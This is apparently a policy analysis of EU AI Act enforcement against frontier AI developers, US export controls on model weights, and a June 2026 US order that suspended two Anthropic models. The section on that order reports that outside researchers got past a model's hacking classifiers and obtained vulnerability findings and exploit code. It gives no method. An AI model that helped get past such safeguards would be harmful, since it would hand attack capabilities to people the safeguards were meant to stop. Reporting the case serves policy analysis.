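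The Commission plans to fill part of the gap with its scientific panel and specialised testing firms, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Some other sources of evidence take less work. The Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on the models, and McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a developer's staff. An employee's account of a test that the company left out of its answers could save inspectors weeks of searching and would help justify a demand for access.

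### What a developer could lose

The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company cannot reduce it by keeping its revenue outside Europe. For most large developers, the European market is probably worth more than the fine. If the hypothetical company that risked a fine of EUR 600 million earned 15% of its EUR 20 billion turnover in the EU, leaving would cost it EUR 3 billion in sales every year. But for a company that earns less than 3% of its revenue there, one maximum fine would exceed a year of European sales. Such a company might leave, though this would not cancel a fine for an earlier refusal. Developers that give their weights away and sell little in Europe may be in this position.

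A fine also matters only to the extent that the Commission can collect it. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce its fines through national courts against property in the member states. American courts have traditionally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments. Google and Microsoft have offices and data centres across Europe, so they could not realistically avoid paying. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less there, but both deal with European users through Irish subsidiaries, and European customers owe them money that a court could perhaps seize. The Commission might first have to show that a subsidiary's assets can be used to pay its parent's fine.

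Most of the large Western developers have also committed in advance by signing the Code of Practice. Amazon and France's Mistral are among the signatories, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory that refused an evaluation would risk losing the advantages of signing. But the Code may be easy to comply with. Martino Lena argues that it lets providers decide what counts as an adequate justification, so a company can meet the requirements while disclosing little. Signing is therefore rather weak evidence that a company would give inspectors access to its model.

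### What weakens the threat

Withdrawal from the market would also hurt Europeans, whose companies and public bodies rely on American models and have no European equivalent to switch to. The June order against Anthropic had already shown how quickly access can end, and three days later the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The Commission has complained of losing American models on Washington's orders, so it would find it awkward to remove them itself. It could instead restrict one model and leave the rest of a company's products on sale, which is a more believable threat because it would do less damage.

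Developers can also delay releasing their models in Europe. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to arrive a few weeks after their launch elsewhere, while companies complete their compliance work. A model may be out of date within months, so developers have some reason not to wait even that long. But until the European release, the Office's authority over the new model is doubtful, and a developer could use the release date to bargain.

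The United States has made the most direct threats. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that promised tariffs and other responses if foreign governments impose unfair fines or taxes on American companies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice and retaliate against it. Trump threatened to use it in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google EUR 2.95 billion in an antitrust case. That December, after a fine on X, the Trade Representative's office named European firms that might face fees or restrictions. Mistral was on the list, so a dispute over digital rules could harm the company that Europe most hopes will reduce its dependence.

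Trade talks have been a less public source of pressure. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", although the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) found that pressure through the negotiations had nonetheless changed enforcement priorities that autumn.

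This pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting. In July 2026 it announced a EUR 890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office sent its first requests a month later. In October Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and EU officials hope this will make Washington more open to global AI rules. But a president can retaliate under Section 301 without a vote in Congress.

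The Commission may risk less American opposition by acting on these incidents than it did in its earlier cases. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. That would be harder to argue about the attack on Hugging Face, itself an American platform. Within days of that attack, two members of the US House, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. Washington could more plausibly object that deep access would expose a security asset, and it has means other than tariffs to prevent that.

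### Escalation or cooperation

Three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them, according to Uuk's November newsletter. The letter calls for the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of escalating measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its strongest argument is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so it asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. It also asks the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

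Others had argued for quick action before the Office's powers took effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organise a similar letter in July, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to concentrate its few staff on the developers of the most capable models. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog. When OpenAI, Anthropic and others pledged in November to maintain shutdown mechanisms, CeSIA objected that the pledge could not be enforced (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

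The Commission has leaned towards cooperation. An official told Soares that the Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and OpenAI describes its work with the Commission as close collaboration. Cooperation is practical because a willing company can explain its systems to a small team and offer things the Office would not have thought to list in a formal decision. ENISA obtained GPT-6 Astra by agreement within about a week of its release. A formal demand could push a company to route every answer through its lawyers, and if the Office lost its first court case over access, later developers would cite the judgment.

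Some of the pressure for restraint comes from within Europe. *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), an October open letter from European entrepreneurs and scientists, makes simpler rules the first of its five priorities. Supporters of enforcement also disagree about its targets. In Bertuzzi's article, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against spending all the Office's resources on the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights.

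The case for cooperation was strongest in August, when the Office had no track record and the companies were volunteering documents. It weakened once the Office found those documents insufficient. As a middle course, the Office could request narrow access to one model, such as access to its internal states on the developer's own servers, while continuing talks with the company. This would need few staff and would not threaten anyone's supply of AI. It would also show whether the developer is willing to let European inspectors in, which written questions cannot establish.

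## Do US export controls forbid giving a model to a foreign regulator?

As of early December 2026, no published US export rule singles out AI models, so an American developer can usually give a European regulator access to a model, its training code or a copy of its weights without a licence. For the 22 months before 19 November, the regulations required a licence for the most advanced weights, but the US government never enforced that requirement. The government can still restrict a single model by writing to its developer, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, though lawyers dispute whether that letter was legal.

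### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Biden administration's last week in office. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. BIS added an entry for model weights to the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of sensitive items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

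The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, which is ten times the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have fallen under the Act's heaviest duties in Europe, but its weights could have been exported freely from the United States. "Parameters" meant any value a model learns in training, and the operation count included fine-tuning as well as the main training run.

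For a simple network, BIS put the number of operations at 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Each parameter takes two operations when the network processes a piece of data and four more when it learns from the result. By this formula, training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold, while training it on 15 trillion would take 9 × 10^25, and the model would not be controlled.

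BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on text written by a large one. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

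Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed their risks "for now". A model built from published weights was also exempt, unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the relevant training total.

The effective threshold for American closed models could also have risen above 10^26 operations as Chinese companies released stronger open models. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, because nobody has much reason to steal a model that is weaker than a free one.

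The rule also applied to weights produced outside the United States. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the US government claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods because they were made with American technology. The version for weights covered models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

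### The exception for allies

Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on whether the destination is friendly or hostile. The control on model weights, however, began with a licence requirement for every country, including allies. BIS argued that a single leak could do extreme damage, because a terrorist group with a copy might keep the model's full capabilities permanently and anyone could send further copies across the world. It therefore applied a "presumption of denial" to applications for most countries, meaning it would refuse them unless the exporter gave a strong reason for approval.

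BIS then made an exception for organisations based in the United States and 18 other places. Ten of them are EU member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 member states, including Luxembourg, Greece, Austria and Poland, were not on the list. Within days, the Commission objected to this division of the single market, though its complaint was mainly about chips.

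AGORA's database entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulation's text, which calls the exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It let a developer send controlled weights without a licence to an organisation headquartered in a listed country. The organisation could keep the weights in an unlisted country, unless that was Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An organisation headquartered outside the listed countries could not qualify by opening an office in one.

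The facility storing the weights also had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" security standard for cloud services. A FedRAMP-accredited assessor had to certify this every year, and the certificate had to be made available to BIS. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used, and people who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access.

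A European regulator might have found these terms hard to accept, because American-accredited assessors would have inspected its own premises. The terms also required any interface through which someone could extract the weights within six months to be a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for questions or fine-tuning. An inspector who wants to read and alter a model's activations at will needs a much wider interface, so the AI Office could have received a copy of the weights and still been unable to run many of the tests it wanted them for.

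The rule placed no new restrictions on people who used models through apps or public APIs. Even if the government had enforced it in full, it would not have stopped the AI Office or ENISA from testing a model over a network.

### How the control ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. Commerce called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

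The announcement did not repeal the rule, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement's legal status. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun a process and described how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May. It found that Commerce had changed the rights and obligations of every company the rule covered by telling its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, and that Commerce had to submit it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it could take effect.

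GAO did not reach the same conclusion about the repeal, because Commerce had not yet carried it out. GAO found that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes the formal process. GAO could not order Commerce to enforce the rule, so the decision probably mattered more to Congress than to developers.

An American company that sent a controlled copy of its weights to Athens in March 2026 without a licence would have broken the regulation as written, while relying on the government's public promise not to enforce it. That promise would have made it difficult for a later administration to punish the company, but the company's lawyers could hardly have told it that the export complied with the rules.

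The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally repealed the diffusion rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The equivalent rule for model weights depended on ECCN 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything.

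### What "remote access" means in the November rule

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts access to computing power, though its title could suggest that a foreigner who uses an American model over the internet now needs permission. Chinese companies cannot freely import the best American chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using such data centres to get around existing restrictions.

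The new rule requires an exporter to get a licence for the chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue the service.

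This requirement does not cover a Commission official who questions a model from Brussels, since the Commission is not a company from one of those countries. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes American companies that report their shipments. It adds no such requirement for Belgium, Luxembourg or Greece. This could matter to a regulator that obtained a model's weights, because it would also need enough chips to run them.

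### Models that stay on American servers

European authorities have so far mostly sought access that does not involve a copy of the weights. Whether someone in Brussels receives an "export" when they use a model hosted in California depends largely on three opinions about cloud computing that BIS gave to companies years before current AI models existed.

In the first, from January 2009, BIS concluded that the export regulations do not apply to the service of providing computing capacity over a network. The customer uses a machine but does not receive it. In a 2011 opinion, BIS advised that cloud providers did not need deemed export licences merely because their foreign employees maintained systems that held customers' controlled data. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014 and applied it to software that customers use remotely.

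According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that hosts software on a US server does not export it by letting foreigners use it from abroad, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, software licence key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows this position considerably but does not overturn it.

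An AI Office inspector who sends questions to a model and reads its answers fits this description well. The same is probably true if the model has no safeguards, because the inspector still receives only outputs. However, if such a model gave a detailed, unpublished method for producing a controlled chemical, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and the developer would have sent it abroad.

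Remote access to a model's internal states is a harder case. When inspectors in Brussels study a model hosted in California, the weights stay in California, but large volumes of activations go to Brussels, and a skilled recipient might be able to reconstruct part of the weights from them. Under the diffusion rule, BIS could have argued that the developer was exporting controlled weights in pieces. That argument is weak now that no entry on the control list covers model weights.

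The opinions give a developer fairly weak protection. BIS based each one on the facts a particular company described, and it can change its interpretation. Congress may also change the law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending in early December. It would extend BIS's authority beyond exports to remote access by certain foreigners. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, and BIS would probably still have to write a new rule before a European inspector needed a licence to query a model. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

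### One model and three European destinations

The difference between the old rule and current law is clearer when a regulator wants a copy of the weights. Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open model comes close to it. Three European bodies each want a copy. In a fourth case, EU officials visit the company to read its training code.

| Case | Diffusion rule as written | Law in December 2026 |
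|---|---|---|
| Weights go to the AI Office in Brussels | No licence if the storage site met the security conditions | No licence |
| Weights go to a Commission data centre in Luxembourg | Probably no licence, on the same conditions | No licence |
| Weights go to ENISA in Athens | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | No licence |
| EU officials read training code in San Francisco | No licence under ECCN 4E091 | No licence for ordinary training code |

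The answers for December 2026 assume that BIS has not sent the company a letter restricting the model.

Belgium was the only one of the three countries on the allied list. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which has its seat in Brussels, so the company could have relied on the AIA exception. BIS wrote the exception with companies in mind and did not explain how it applied to an international body. The word "entity" is broad enough to include the Commission, but a cautious exporter might have asked BIS to confirm.

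The Luxembourg case depends on the same reading. Luxembourg was not on the list, but AIA eligibility depended on where the recipient was headquartered. The Commission could therefore have stored the weights in its own data centre in Luxembourg, just as a German company could have stored them in Austria. If BIS had instead treated the Luxembourg site as a separate organisation, the company exporting the weights would have needed a licence and would probably not have received one.

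ENISA would have had the most difficulty getting weights. Its headquarters are in Athens, and Greece was not on the list. Its Brussels office would not have helped, because AIA excluded organisations based outside the listed countries. The company could have argued that the EU, headquartered in Brussels, is ENISA's "ultimate parent company". That argument seems weak, since the EU is not a company and ENISA has its own legal personality. The rule would thus have made it easier to give weights to the body that can fine American developers than to ENISA, which wants their models for cyber defence.

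The rule also covered "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so sending the weights to Brussels first would not have avoided the problem. The AI Office would have needed American permission to share its copy with ENISA. The same would have applied if it had hired a testing firm headquartered in Vienna as an independent expert, because Austria was not on the list either. In practice, the US government could have vetoed anyone's holding the weights during a European evaluation.

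The law of December 2026 treats the three destinations the same. The weights are still subject to the export regulations, but they fall under EAR99, the category for items that no entry describes. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, unless they know of a prohibited use or user, such as a weapons programme or a company under sanctions.

A specialised hacking model might need closer review. The control list still covers products "specially designed" to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", along with some of the related technology. A general model that is good at hacking probably does not meet that test, but a model trained for little else could come closer to meeting it. However, BIS has a licence exception for cybersecurity items that covers most countries, and part of the control does not apply to vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

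An older exception for "cooperating governments" lets exporters send many controlled items to agencies of friendly national governments, and to NATO, for official use. It does not cover the Commission or ENISA, which are EU bodies. The exception does make room for European nuclear inspectors, since exporters may send equipment to Euratom for official safeguards work, but it has no equivalent provision for AI inspectors. They do not need one at the moment. If BIS controlled weights again, a Greek ministry might qualify for the exception when ENISA could not, though even that is uncertain, because BIS described AIA as the only exception available for ECCN 4E091.

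### Reading source code in San Francisco

A visit by EU officials to read training code can involve several deemed exports. If the officials are German, Greek and Luxembourgish, the company has to check the export rules for three destinations. An official who was born in China and later became a French citizen counts as French.

The diffusion rule would not have required a licence for any of these officials to read training code, because ECCN 4E091 covered only a model's weights, the values it learns in training. BIS chose to control weights because it reasoned that a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Ordinary training code was not on the control list before the rule and is not on it now.

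The developer still needs to know what else is in the files it shows. Unpublished source code for strong encryption, which a company might use to protect its weights, is on the control list even for most allied countries and requires a licence or an exception. The company might therefore sensibly separate its security software from its training code before the inspectors arrive. That might not satisfy the AI Office, which may want to know how well the weights are protected.

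Under the diffusion rule, the visit would have been more complicated if the officials had worked with the weights themselves, because each person's lawful access would have depended on their employer. BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in listed countries. An established AI Office official of any nationality would probably have qualified, because the Commission is based in Belgium, which was on the list. Staff from ENISA would not have qualified, and neither would many of the outside experts whom the Commission can appoint. A professor at the University of Warsaw, for example, works for a Polish institution, and Poland was not on the list.

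### Letters and sudden changes

BIS can restrict an item without putting it on the control list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for particular exports as soon as the company receives it. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before it published a general rule. A letter about a model could specify the weights, the recipients or both.

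A letter from BIS may be harder for a foreign regulator to deal with than a published rule. Nvidia had to tell its investors about the 2022 letter because it is a listed company, but a privately owned developer has no such duty. The AI Office might then learn of a restriction only from the company refusing it access, with no official text to check. However, BIS's powers to send these letters mostly concern weapons and military or intelligence uses. If BIS used them to keep a model from a civilian regulator in an allied country, the developer would have reasonable grounds to challenge the decision, but it might not want to.

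The general control on weights could also return quickly. When BIS issued the diffusion rule, it relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets it change export rules without advance notice or public comment. The Commission has to set a deadline for the developer in its access decisions. If a company had 30 days to hand over its weights, BIS could start requiring a licence for the export before the deadline.

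## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic do?

The order required Anthropic to get a US government licence before letting any foreign national use its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. The government withdrew it before any court ruled on whether it was legal, and reserved the right to impose it again.

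### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that appear to involve help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws. The US government and AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

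Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government acted after it learned of their report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies. Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes a requirement covering exports, re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and deemed exports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace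 Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer that sued over the order.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, lawful residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the export regulations. A German engineer with permanent residence could therefore probably have kept working with the models, while a German colleague on a temporary visa could not.

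Anthropic complied the same day. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to the two models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. The company objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

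### The partner list and the withdrawal

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

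Under this arrangement a French engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but the French government's cybersecurity agency could not. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so Fable 5, which Anthropic had considered safe for the public, stayed offline longer than Mythos 5, which it had given only to selected partners.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In a letter that day, he named three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic made further commitments in its own announcement. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the US government expanded access to the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised computing power for government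 testing and advance copies of its threat reports.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

News reports differed on whether foreign users had to prove their nationality when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's announcement settles this, because the model became available on 1 July "to users globally" with no nationality check among the conditions. At least some of the confusion came from a false report by the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality-based controls. The site retracted this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026).

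Mythos 5 returned on narrower terms. After 30 June, Anthropic did not need a licence to give foreign partners access, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government on expanding access to domestic and international partners. A foreign agency without access in July was therefore waiting on an informal understanding between Anthropic and the government, and no order was in force that the agency could read or contest.

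### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

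The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It allows BIS to tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that such users might obtain the two models. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, he did not explain what those users could do with the models.

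### Does using a model over a network count as an export?

Foreign customers used Fable 5 by sending questions to it over the internet, without receiving a copy. BIS had advised companies for years that this kind of use is not an export, and Mayer Brown calls the department's new position novel. The firm adds that the pending Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if BIS already had authority over remote access.

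Mayer Brown also doubts that the regulations cover the model itself. To count as "technology", the model must be information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. Mayer Brown offers a possible narrower reading of the letter, in which the government might answer that it was concerned about what the model produces, since working attack code could be controlled even if the model is not. That reading would justify restricting some of Fable 5's answers, but hardly the whole model.

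The Harvard Law Review essay suggests another defence, a rule that exempts widely disseminated software from the EAR. This defence seems weaker than the argument about remote use. Anyone could open an account for Fable 5, but Anthropic never published the model itself.

Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic could have left both models running as long as it sent no copies abroad. But its managers would have had only an hour and a half to decide whether to rely on that reading, and a mistake could have led to prosecution. Most companies in that position would follow the broadest plausible reading, so a foreign regulator may lose access under an order that would not survive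 in court.

### A rule about named countries, applied to the whole world

The order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies, although Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. BIS has regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

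The government's best argument is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer can use an account registered in Belgium, so a licence requirement limited to China might achieve very little. US officials also had some reason to worry about friendly countries. Semafor reported that they were concerned Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

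This answer is somewhat persuasive for a product that anyone can sign up for, but much less so for a government agency in an allied country, whose staff Anthropic could identify by name. And if the possibility of diversion is enough to justify a worldwide ban, the list of countries in section 744.22 no longer limits anything, because almost any item can be passed on.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure behind the order. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, by their reading, section 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed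 letter did not require one.

### The government's case on the facts

Kessler's testimony, reported by S&P Global (2026), is the fullest public defence of the order. He would not confirm a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said this kind of assessment was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

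The shared design of the two models supports his case. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them, so officials had reason to take any bypass seriously before they knew how far it went. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. Three days after the order, law professor Alan Rozenshtein also wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

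Anthropic's later account makes the order harder to defend. The company repeated the tests and found that several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one exploit. Chinese intelligence would therefore have gained little from this technique. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in publicising that judgement, but it came from CAISI, the body to which Kessler had referred the committee.

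Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it as a security risk. The treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against this explanation, because on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. But OpenAI had agreed to this, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

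The evidence seems to support a short pause while officials studied Amazon's report more strongly than 18 days of controls on every foreigner. It also supports restrictions on Mythos 5 more strongly than restrictions on Fable 5, because Mythos 5 was more capable and had fewer safeguards, and licensing would have been practical for its few known users.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion is American but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the case.

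Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act. The last claim would have been hard to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The claim that the Commerce Department had no authority over remote access was probably stronger.

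No judge decided either point. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed at the end of July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). If the government issues a similar order, a court will have to start from the beginning, and the order could again end before the court rules.

### What it meant for foreign regulators

The order made no exception for governments. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Commission official type a question into Fable 5's public website. Even this shallowest kind of access, which any customer could buy on 11 June, was gone a day later. AISI lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The order also applied to foreign nationals who tested models for American organisations, at least until Lutnick exempted the foreign staff of the organisations on his list.

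The order may not have covered test reports and other documents about the models, since the published parts of the letter concern the models themselves. The AI Office had no chance to test this because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, a month after the order ended. Anthropic therefore never had to choose between an American prohibition and a binding European demand.

Allied governments had no warning. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The Commission had been discussing access to Mythos for ENISA only days before the order. It also took its case to the White House, because Anthropic could no longer grant access by itself.

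In theory, a licence could have given the regulator access, but Anthropic would have had to apply on the regulator's behalf. On 18 June, the four House members were still asking what criteria the department would use and how long a decision would take. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need that review. Approving access for one European inspector could therefore have taken longer than imposing the ban on all foreigners.

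### The European response

On Sunday 14 June, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Luca Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Virkkunen said more bluntly the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also called for swift measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology.

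Virkkunen's reply is a fair objection to an order that treated Germany like Russia, but it does not fully answer the American argument. Lutnick had written that the models might pass to military intelligence in hostile countries, and this could happen through a trustworthy country with poor controls. A more persuasive offer might have explained how European agencies would vet their staff and protect their accounts.

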